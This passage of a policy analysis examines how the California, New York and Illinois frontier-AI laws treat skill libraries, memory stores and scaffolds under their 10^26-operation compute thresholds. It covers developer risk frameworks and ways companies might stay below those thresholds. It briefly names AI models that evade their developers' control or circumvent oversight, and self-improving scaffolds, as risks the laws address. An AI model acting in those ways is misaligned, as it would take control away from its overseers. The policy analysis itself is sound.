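The main weakness of the broad reading is where the definition of "model" came from. The law firm Davis Polk traces California's wording to the OECD. Sun and colleagues blame the OECD's shifting use of "model" and "system" for much of the confusion over these terms. The California Legislature's unsuccessful *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, used the same words to define "artificial intelligence" in general, and SB 53 reused them to define an "artificial intelligence model". SB 53's drafters seem more likely to have reused a stock definition than to have decided to include scaffolds and memory stores.

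Illinois's law does not define "artificial intelligence model". It defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to a statute on digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses. That definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 550/5*, also describes a "machine-based system", but it applies to the technology as a whole. An Illinois court would have to give "model" its ordinary or technical meaning, and the technical definition that Sun and colleagues propose covers only trained parameters and their architecture. The best argument for the broad reading is therefore unavailable in Illinois, although the clause on computation is the same there. It would be strange for identical clauses in laws based on a common template to cover skill libraries in two states but not in the third.

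The narrow reading is the better one for all three states. An official answer is most likely to come from New York, because the office that will administer its law, within the Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement it. Such a rule could explain what a material modification is, but it probably could not replace the figure of 10^26.

### What the broad reading would change for Case A

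Even if the broad reading is right, it makes almost no difference to Case A. The clause adds the computation spent on a modification to the total, and writing skills takes very little. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose the company's agent processes 10 billion tokens to write its skill library. The computation is

2 × (3×10^11) × 10^10 = 6×10^21 operations,

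which is less than 0.02% of what the company used to train the model. The company would have to write more than 10,000 libraries of this size to reach the threshold. Its estimate of the original training compute could easily be wrong by a far larger amount.

A regulator might argue that the jobs in which the agent gained its skills should also count toward the threshold. If those jobs took a trillion tokens, they would add 6×10^23 operations, or 1.7% of the original training, and the model would still be far below the threshold.

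The regulator could go further and count all use of the model, on the theory that the agent may learn something from any job. The company would then reach the threshold after

(10^26 − 3.6×10^25) ÷ (2 × 3×10^11) ≈ 1.07×10^14 tokens,

or about 107 trillion. At 300 billion tokens a day, this would take just under a year.

| Computation added to the total | Tokens | Operations | Compared with original training |
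|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the skills | 10 billion | 6×10^21 | 0.017% |
| The jobs that the skills came from | 1 trillion | 6×10^23 | 1.7% |
| All use, up to the threshold | 107 trillion | 6.4×10^25 | 178% |

Counting all use toward the threshold would give absurd results. Two companies with equally large and equally busy models would cross it on the same day, even if one company's agent learned from every job and the other's saved nothing. Even a small, old foundation model would eventually become a frontier model if it had enough customers. The California Legislature is unlikely to have intended this, since it wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The clause also covers only modifications that "the developer applies", which is a poor description of a customer's ordinary request. That wording would exclude skills that customers write for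 themselves, but probably not skills that Case A's own agent writes and keeps.

The underlying problem is that the laws measure how much computation an improvement uses, not how much it improves the model. Even if Case A's skill library improved the model as much as further training up to the threshold would have, the company would add only 6×10^21 operations to its total.

### Wider definitions in earlier bills

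SB 1047 was broader in scope than the present laws. It defined a "covered model" by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, but it also extended the developer's duties to any "covered model derivative". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with modifications other than fine-tuning, and copies "combined with other software".

The bill also defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means. Its examples included fine-tuning, removing safeguards, integrating the model into other software, and "providing the model with access to tools or data". A memory store provides data, and a skill library usually provides both data and tools. The developer would have had to explain in detail how its testing assessed the risks of such modifications. It would also have been prohibited from releasing a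 model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or other critical harm.

This design avoids the problem of counting tokens. Training compute determines which models the law covers, and the developer must consider what those models could do with other software attached. SB 1047 would have treated a skill library that cost almost nothing to write like any other way of making the model more dangerous. But it would not have covered Case A either, because a derivative has to start from a covered model, and the company's model is below 10^26 operations. It would have covered the frontier model that Case B's start-up uses, and that model's developer would have had to consider services like the start-up's before releasing the model.

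The category of derivatives was very wide, because almost every product combines a model with other software. The California Legislature limited it by excluding harms to which the model made no material contribution. SB 53 drops the category but keeps a similar exclusion. If a model is above the threshold, harm from the model and a skill library together can therefore still count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, as long as the model contributed materially.

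Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces his veto message and calls SB 53, which he signed a year later, "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 still selects models by training compute, so it leaves his objection unaddressed. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation.

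New York's first bill, as introduced in the text published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The bill would have covered the smaller model however little computation its own training took, and so accounted for capability passed from one model to another.

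Its definition of distillation would nevertheless have missed external stores, because it required someone to train the smaller model. Researchers improved Mistral Large by giving it Claude Sonnet 5's memory, without training any model. The legal result would have been different if they had achieved the same gain by fine-tuning Mistral on Claude's output.

A separate provision required each large developer to describe how it tested whether its frontier model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another model in a way that produced critical risk. A developer could have met this duty by testing its model with memory and skills attached. The 2026 replacement omits both this duty and the provision on distillation. It requires large developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it does not specify that they must test the model in combination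 with anything else. The replacement and SB 53 both require new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model. It is unclear how that phrase applies to external stores.

### How the states can change the definition

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The clause on material modifications is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the department can propose a clearer version. The required review does not include the definition of "artificial intelligence model".

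The department can only recommend changes to the definition. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to adjust which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says the department has "broader regulatory authority" than New York's law provided, but any change to the definition needs a new statute. The committee expects the department to be free to suggest criteria based on a model's capabilities.

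The statute lists criteria for the department to consider, and most of them favour counting training compute. Under these criteria, a company should be able to find out as early as possible, preferably before training, whether the law will apply to it. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A test based on external stores would do badly on all of these criteria, because most of a skill library doesn't exist until customers have used the agent, its effect on capability varies from task to task, and outsiders usually can't see it. But the department also has a general duty to make the definitions "accurately reflect technological developments". LawAI, a research institute, argued in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that distillation, more efficient algorithms and the growing effect of inference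 compute could all make training thresholds obsolete. LawAI wrote these comments for an earlier state working group, not for the department's review.

The California Department of Technology accepted comments on the three definitions until the end of May 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the commenters' names. In August, the review's entry in the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the January deadline but no report. On 18 November, the governor's office released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards use SB 53's definition, models below the threshold will be exempt from binding safety rules as well as duties to disclose.

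The simplest change would be to lower the threshold, for example to the 10^25 operations that Anthropic recommends. This would cover Case A's model, but only because of the compute used to train it, so deleting every skill would not change the result. Another company's model trained with 9×10^24 operations would still not be covered, whatever its agent had learned.

Other states may follow whatever California decides, since two have already copied its definition. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect the rest of the United States and other countries. New York's and Illinois's own reviews start later. The New York office must include any recommended updates in a yearly report from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from January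 2029.

### Federal law

Congress could override (preempt) the state laws with a federal definition. A definition in a federal law or regulation could also influence them indirectly, because California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. So far the federal government has offered little to align with. Crowell & Moring describe an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for frontier models but set no compute threshold, leaving that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

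Two drafts of a federal statute appeared in 2026, the Great American AI Act in June and a Senate draft in September. Neither has been enacted, so the state definitions remain in force. If Congress enacts either draft, the effect on external stores will depend on both which models the law covers and which state laws it preempts. If it covered only models above 10^26 operations but barred states from regulating AI models of any size, Case A would fall outside the federal law, and no state could lower its own threshold to include it. If it barred only state rules on models above the federal threshold, states could still regulate agents built on smaller models.

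The Illinois law gives the state exclusive power to regulate "artificial intelligence frontier models". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine takes this to mean that cities may not regulate AI. But the wording is narrower, and if "frontier model" means the same there as in the rest of the law, a city could still regulate Case A's agent.

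## When an updated system counts as a modified model

The frontier model behind Case B's service took more than 10^26 operations to train, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover it. Suppose its developer decides to compete with the start-up. Six months after releasing the model, the developer adds a persistent memory for each customer and a skill library that all customers share, without changing the model's weights. The developer's revenue was above $500 million last year, which makes it a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. Whether it must reassess the model's risks depends mainly on what "deploy" and "substantially modified" mean.

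### The transparency report

All three laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in a system card, and Illinois's law calls for the summaries to be machine-readable. In practice, having to report on a modified version should lead to a fresh assessment, because the developer would otherwise have only old results to summarise.

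The duty applies if the developer deploys something new or substantially modified. The launch of the memory feature probably counts as deployment. AGORA's copy of the California law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and customers now get the model in a new product. The definition excludes access that mainly serves to develop or evaluate the model. The Illinois General Assembly added research to this exception. A trial with a few outside testers might therefore not count as deployment.

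The second condition is harder to apply because none of the laws defines "substantially modified" or gives examples. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) uses the same phrase in its outline of a federal law under which developers would update their system cards after such a change.

The dispute over "material modifications" in the compute trigger also arises here, but the broad reading is stronger. The duty to report exists to inform the public about risk and doesn't depend on counting operations. An agent that learns from its work may pose different risks from one that forgets everything. But the change must still be to a "frontier model", and the definition of "deploy" lists "modification" and "combination with other software" separately. If attaching a skill library modified the model, the second item would add little. Items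 in statutory lists often overlap, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes the narrow reading somewhat more likely.

### Tests that developers write for themselves

The legislatures largely left companies to decide when an updated system counts as a modified model. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The text published by the New York State Senate requires the developer to describe this "in detail". Illinois requires the framework only from January 2028, a year after its duty to publish transparency reports begins. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide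 which versions qualify.

Google and OpenAI have published quite different tests. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs a full new assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google usually checks for such changes after a round of post-training. The test does not mention tools, memory or scaffolds, although Google tries to use suitable scaffolding in its evaluations. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers compliance with Californian and European rules. It doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified", but it commits the company to updating a model's report if the case for accepting the model's risks has weakened, for example because of further training or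 because "integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. Such integrations could include memory and skills, though OpenAI doesn't name them. The commitment applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

A developer's test has legal force once it is in the framework, because large developers must comply with what they publish. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The company said it was confident that it had complied.

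But a developer can change its test, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a further risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google added the second condition, about its reasons for accepting the risks, in April 2026. As written, the framework now requires a full assessment for fewer updates, though it also explains more clearly how Google checks for changes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

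New York could use its rulemaking power to limit this discretion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no rulemaking power as broad. A New York rule could, for instance, require developers to treat a new memory feature as a substantial modification if it raises scores on tests of dangerous abilities by a set amount.

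### Duties that extend beyond the weights

Some of the other duties clearly concern more than the weights. Catastrophic risk, in all three laws, means a significant and foreseeable chance that a frontier model will play a material part in a disaster because of how its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

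- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer that sells its model with memory and skills is deploying it in that form, so a risk assessment should consider what the whole agent can do. Tests of the bare model would miss part of the risk. The assessment should also consider agents that other companies build with the model, because the developer makes it available for combination with their software. However, this definition of deployment affects only what an assessment should cover, not when the developer has to carry one out.

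The rules on internal use come closest to regular oversight. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk. This duty applies even if the developer hasn't deployed or modified a model. If its engineers built a skill library that made the model much better at finding software flaws, and the company assessed the risk, it would have to include the result in its next summary.

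The word "any" weakens the requirement, because developers must summarize whatever assessments they have made, but the laws don't say that they must make a new one each quarter. A developer's framework determines how often it makes them. California also lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, whereas New York has to agree to one. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that developers consider asking for less frequent summaries. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders are unlikely to learn that a store has made a model more dangerous.

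Google's framework gives a reason to consider internal use. One of its thresholds concerns AI that has substantially accelerated AI development, and Google expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". To judge how close it is to this threshold, Google may use evidence about its own research progress as well as tests of the model. The evidence about research progress would reflect gains from memory, tools and skills even if the weights had not changed. OpenAI's framework is narrower, applying to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

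From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

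An auditor could find that a developer had launched a memory feature without applying its own test for modifications, and would have to report this if the deviation was material. But the audit is about compliance, so if the developer's test covers only changes to the weights and the developer applied it correctly, the auditor has no deviation to report, however much the agent has improved.

A few provisions, however, cover only the weights. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, and one kind of "critical safety incident" is unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury. Neither provision covers the theft of a skill library, although a thief could use the library with another model. Other kinds of incident don't depend on the weights. If a developer loses control of a model and it injures someone, the developer must report this within 15 days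 in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois, whether or not a memory store contributed.

### Harm in combination with other software

All three laws exclude from their definitions of catastrophic risk any harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This also limits the assessments and summaries that use the term.

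Suppose a skill contains a finished program for breaking into a hospital's network. If the model only starts the program, the model's developer has a good argument that the harm is excluded. That argument is much weaker if the model picks the target, adapts the program to the hospital's defences and revises its approach after each failure. The model has then contributed materially, even if it would have failed without the skill. The wording does not require the model to be the main cause.

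In cases between these, the answer may depend on which comparison is used, and the laws don't specify one. In SkillsBench's flood-forecasting task, agents almost always failed without the skill, which would suggest that the skill supplied most of the capability. But the skill can't do the task without a model, so a developer might instead keep the skill and replace its frontier model with a weaker one. If the weaker model did just as well, the developer could argue that the frontier model's contribution was immaterial. This argument could succeed in some cases, because stores often work with several models, but it would be difficult to make for a task that only the best models can do even with the skill.

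### Growth after release

Every customer's memory is empty when the developer launches its memory feature, so an assessment at launch can't test what the agent will learn later. A year later the agent may be far more capable, but the developer has not deployed anything new, because the customer already had access to the model and the agent has only saved more files. Even on a broad reading of "substantially modified", the developer would not have to publish a new transparency report, because that requires both a substantial modification and a new deployment.

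The shared library is a less clear case. If the developer reviews new skills and releases them to all customers each month, each release could count as a deployment. If the agent adds skills automatically, it is hard to identify any moment of deployment. The broad reading could place a heavier burden on a developer that reviews its skills than on one that lets them accumulate unchecked.

Developers can reply that a good assessment at launch allows for later improvement. Google tries to test what systems built on its models will probably be able to do, and sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous level. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, partly because scaffolds keep improving. If the margin is wide enough, a growing store of memory, tools and skills doesn't invalidate the original result. But the laws don't require developers to check later whether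 the capability added by the store has exceeded that margin. The yearly review they require covers only the framework, not each model.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection. A developer could violate it by continuing to advertise its launch results after its own later tests had shown a much greater risk. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that never repeated the tests would be in a safer legal position than one that repeated them and kept quiet about the results.

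The table shows how the duties apply to a large frontier developer if "substantially modified" has no official definition.

| Change | New transparency report and risk assessment | Other duties that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new frontier model | Required | Review of risks before release |
| The developer trains an existing model further | Depends on the developer's test | Review of risks under its framework |
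| The developer adds memory or a skill library to its service | Depends on the developer's test | Illinois audit of whether it applied the test |
| The developer's staff use the model with a new store | Not required | Summary of any internal-use assessment |
| A customer's store grows | Not required | Incident report if serious harm follows |

Whether adding the memory feature counts as modifying the model could depend on the wording of the test. Under OpenAI's wording, a developer would have to update its report if the feature materially increased risk, at least for a model that is also subject to the EU AI Act. Under Google's wording, the feature might give the model "meaningful new capabilities", but the usual check follows a round of post-training, and there hasn't been one. If the developer later trained the model on the lessons in its skill library, that would prompt a check, even if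 the agent could do only what it could already do with the library attached.

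## Staying below a compute threshold by improving the scaffold

A developer whose largest model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train has no frontier model, so it never has to decide whether a memory feature modifies one. It can keep improving its product in any way that adds little or nothing to the count of training operations. The several ways of doing this differ in cost and in how the law treats them.

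### Ability that the count leaves out

The most direct substitute for training compute is inference compute. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can make several attempts and submit the best one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and some test can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. They are not, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the CyberEvolver hacking tests, making four times as many attempts barely improved the results. The effect may be much larger on suitable tasks. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly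 or reasons more deeply. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

Game-playing programs relied on inference compute long before language models did. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue evaluated more than 100 million positions a second during play, using brute-force search and handcrafted rules. A law that counted only training operations would not have covered Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, had a trained network, but it played far better when a search program ran alongside it.

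A developer has to pay for inference compute on every task. An external store keeps the results of earlier work, so the agent can find a method once by trial and error and then reuse it with little compute. Retrieval supplies facts that a small model hasn't memorised, a skill supplies a procedure, and a self-edited scaffold supplies better tools and checks.

Distillation looks similar from the customer's side, but it changes weights. Suppose a company trains a small model with 30 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger one. The small model's training compute is

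6 × (3×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 3.6×10^23 operations,

or 0.36% of the American threshold. The state laws count those operations, though they add nothing for the training of the larger model. If the larger model wrote a skill library instead, the count would not move at all on the narrow reading of "material modifications", which the table assumes.

| Source of ability | Do the weights change? | Added to the training count | Cost at each use |
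|---|---|---|---|
| More inference compute | No | Nothing | The full extra computation |
| Retrieval from a memory store | No | Nothing | A search and a longer input |
| Skill library | No | Nothing | Reading the skill |
| Self-edited scaffold | No | Nothing | Varies with the design |
| Distillation | Yes | The small model's own training | None |

### The gap that Case A has to close

Case A's model took 3.6×10^25 operations to train. To match a model at the threshold, its agent needs a compute-equivalent gain of

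10^26 ÷ (3.6×10^25) ≈ 2.8.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had estimated gains above 5. If the company's skill library gives a fivefold gain, which is only an illustrative figure, the agent performs like a model trained with

5 × (3.6×10^25) = 1.8×10^26 operations.

The legal count stays at 3.6×10^25. Even on the broad reading, writing the library would raise it by less than 0.02%.

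The fivefold gain applies only to tasks the library helps with. On customs forms, the agent might perform like a model trained with 1.8×10^26 operations, but on an unfamiliar chemistry question it would perform no better than the smaller model it runs on.

The calculation also compares an agent that has a library with a model that has none. If a rival attaches an equally good library to a model at 10^26, the rival's agent performs like a model trained with 5×10^26, and the ratio between them is 2.8 again. The threshold would then still rank the two companies correctly, but a system at the threshold would be more capable than its training compute indicates. This is the more serious error in a law about catastrophic harm, because an agent that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a competitor's agent is better at it.

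A legislature could account for gains from scaffolding when it sets the threshold. If scaffolding routinely improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by g would, a threshold of T exempts systems that perform like models trained with up to g × T. To cover every system as capable as an unscaffolded model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to be 10^26 ÷ g, which is 2×10^25 for a fivefold gain and 10^25 for a tenfold gain.

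The drawback is that the law would also cover companies whose models have no store and no special ability. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that would use a threshold of 10^25. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

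### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

Suppose a developer deliberately avoids the state laws by cutting a planned training run from 1.2×10^26 operations to 9×10^25, and spends the savings on its scaffold. Another developer might make the same choices because skills are cheap and customers like them. The laws treat the two alike, since the definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on a developer's purpose. The first developer could also plausibly say it chose the smaller run to save money, since that run costs about $21 million less at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used.

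Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, give the fullest list of ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference than would normally be efficient. The American state laws probably block most of these methods, because a developer must add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. The clause names fine-tuning, and expanding a model or reusing its parts changes weights. Only extra inference clearly falls outside the requirement, because it involves no further training. Skill libraries and self-edited scaffolds fall outside it for the same reason.

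A developer could do these things, but Ansari's summary names no company that has done them to escape a law. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the threshold, but it seems unlikely that the company kept them there to avoid regulation, because it has recommended a threshold ten times lower and its models were already below 10^26 before any of the state laws existed. In March 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The federal executive order had used the same threshold until January 2025, but it only required companies to report.

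If a company were doing this on purpose, outsiders would have trouble finding out. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked American order depended on figures that developers report themselves. No authority could independently check whether a developer had got around the thresholds through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread over several places. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work. Even a perfect meter on every chip would find no violation in Case A, because the company would have reported its training compute correctly.

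### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The clearest evidence that capable models can stay under the threshold involves progress in algorithms and has little to do with scaffolds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan says rapid progress in algorithms is why most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He disclosed this together with the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text.

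The figures in that article show how much capability can differ between models with similar pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning, which changes the weights and whose compute counts toward the state laws' thresholds. Scaffolds may also explain some of the differences, because the evaluation setups varied between models. Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed.

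How the disclosure bears on the law depends partly on which training the figure covers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models were not below 10^26 just because the company had left out that later stage of training. However, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) gives the figure as operations per training run, while the legal count is cumulative. If Anthropic made several models by continuing to train one base, and counted only the newest run for each, some of them could be nearer the legal threshold than the disclosure suggests.

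"Most" also allows for exceptions. Another user in the same thread, Vladimir_Nesov, thinks the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for California's law, so it already treats itself as a frontier developer, but that status does not bring all its models under the law. A frontier developer must produce transparency reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, and must assess catastrophic risks only from frontier models. The state laws therefore require no report for a Claude model below the threshold, whether or not it has a large skill library and however it compares with larger Claude models.

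California will have to deal with this when it reviews its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the aim that the term "frontier developer" should apply to those "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". When the Legislature wrote the definition, training compute was a fair guide to who was at the frontier. A start-up that now reached the frontier with training runs of 5×10^25 operations would not count as a frontier developer, because its runs would be below the compute threshold.

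Better algorithms and better scaffolds have the same effect on the trigger, because both leave the legal count lower than the capability would suggest. They also add up. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a new model trained with Case A's 3.6×10^25 operations would match an older one at 10^26 after somewhere between seven months and a year and a half, with no skill library at all. If a developer combined a threefold gain from algorithms with a fivefold gain from a store, and the two gains multiplied, it could match the older model with

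10^26 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7×10^24 operations,

which is below even the threshold that Anthropic recommends. The gains may overlap, in which case it would need somewhat more.

### What defenders of thresholds reply

Critics had made the general point well before the disclosure. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, that more compute doesn't always bring more risk, and that thresholds ignore what happens when people use a model. Ansari goes further, arguing that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

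Few defenders of compute thresholds dispute that compute is a crude proxy. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter, and Ansari accepts this use too. A first filter can flag many harmless models, since later testing will clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because nobody tests the models it misses. At 10^26, the American threshold now misses some models that advanced the frontier. It also has no second stage to correct the error, since a model has duties if it is above the threshold and none if it is below, whatever its tests show.

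Lowering the threshold would make the filter effective again for a time, but experts disagree about whether to lower or raise it. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, as Ansari notes, while Anthropic wants the American one lowered to 10^25. Part of the disagreement is about what the filter is for. A threshold meant to identify the few largest developers has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to identify every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient and scaffolds improve.

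Another defence is that a weak model limits what a scaffold can achieve. The experiments partly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory stayed well below Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. But the limit is not always low. Mistral Large using Claude Sonnet 5's memory did better than Claude without a memory, and some scaffolds lifted GPT-5.4-mini above a bare GPT-5.4. The defence works best for models far below the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 operations would need a hundredfold gain, and no experiment on external stores has come close to showing that across a wide range of tasks. Case A needs only a 2.8-fold gain, so the limits of its base model do very little to protect the threshold.

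Legislators could also add capability tests. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as practical but accept that they need capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Anthropic now proposes a similar combination: tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with outside evaluators who can see the laboratory's internal processes. Of these replies, only a capability test could directly measure what a skill library adds, provided that the testers attach the library and repeat the test as it grows.

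California's criteria favour early answers but leave room for a test between training and release. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, the department must consider whether a person can find out if they are covered "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, with earlier determinations as an aim "if possible". This weakens the usual objection to such a test, which is that a developer can't know the result in advance. The test would catch a library that ships with the product, but not one that customers' jobs fill up over the following year.

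California's recommendations of November 2026 take a similar approach. According to the Governor of California, they include independent testing at every stage, including deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. An agent that rewrites its scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, produces a better agent but not a new model. If the Legislature copies the description into a statute, a developer could argue that the cap doesn't apply to scaffold changes.

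An AI statute could also include an anti-avoidance clause, which would cover a developer who kept a training run small mainly to escape the statute's duties. Tax codes often have a similar clause that lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape tax. An AI version would work against some abuses, such as splitting one run between two affiliated companies. It would not cover Case A, whose skill library is an ordinary product feature with a commercial purpose. The regulator would also need evidence of motive, which is hard to infer from a small run because using less compute is a normal engineering goal.

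Ansari prefers to add controls where the model runs, and rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the deployer cooperates and users lack great technical resources. The company in Case A both develops and deploys its agent, so these controls would depend on its willingness to monitor that agent.

### Counting training and inference together

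Since inference can substitute for training, a law might combine the compute used for both into one number. That number could build on a theory by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. In their model, training gives a network a graph of connected skills, meaning abilities learned in the weights rather than files in a library. Inference is a partly random walk through that graph towards an answer, and longer or more numerous walks improve the odds of success. The theory reproduces the earlier experimental finding that each tenfold increase in inference compute adds roughly the same number of points to accuracy. It describes performance and does not set a legal limit, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think that policy also needs a unified view of training and inference.

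Turning it into a legal measure is awkward. Adding up all the inference a model ever performs would make any popular model a frontier model in the end. Adding the inference for a single task changes nothing. If Case A's agent uses 100,000 tokens on a job, that is

2 × (3×10^11) × 10^5 = 6×10^16 operations,

about one part in 600 million of the training compute. A useful measure would need an exchange rate between the two. One simple form is

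E = C × (I ÷ I₀)^a,

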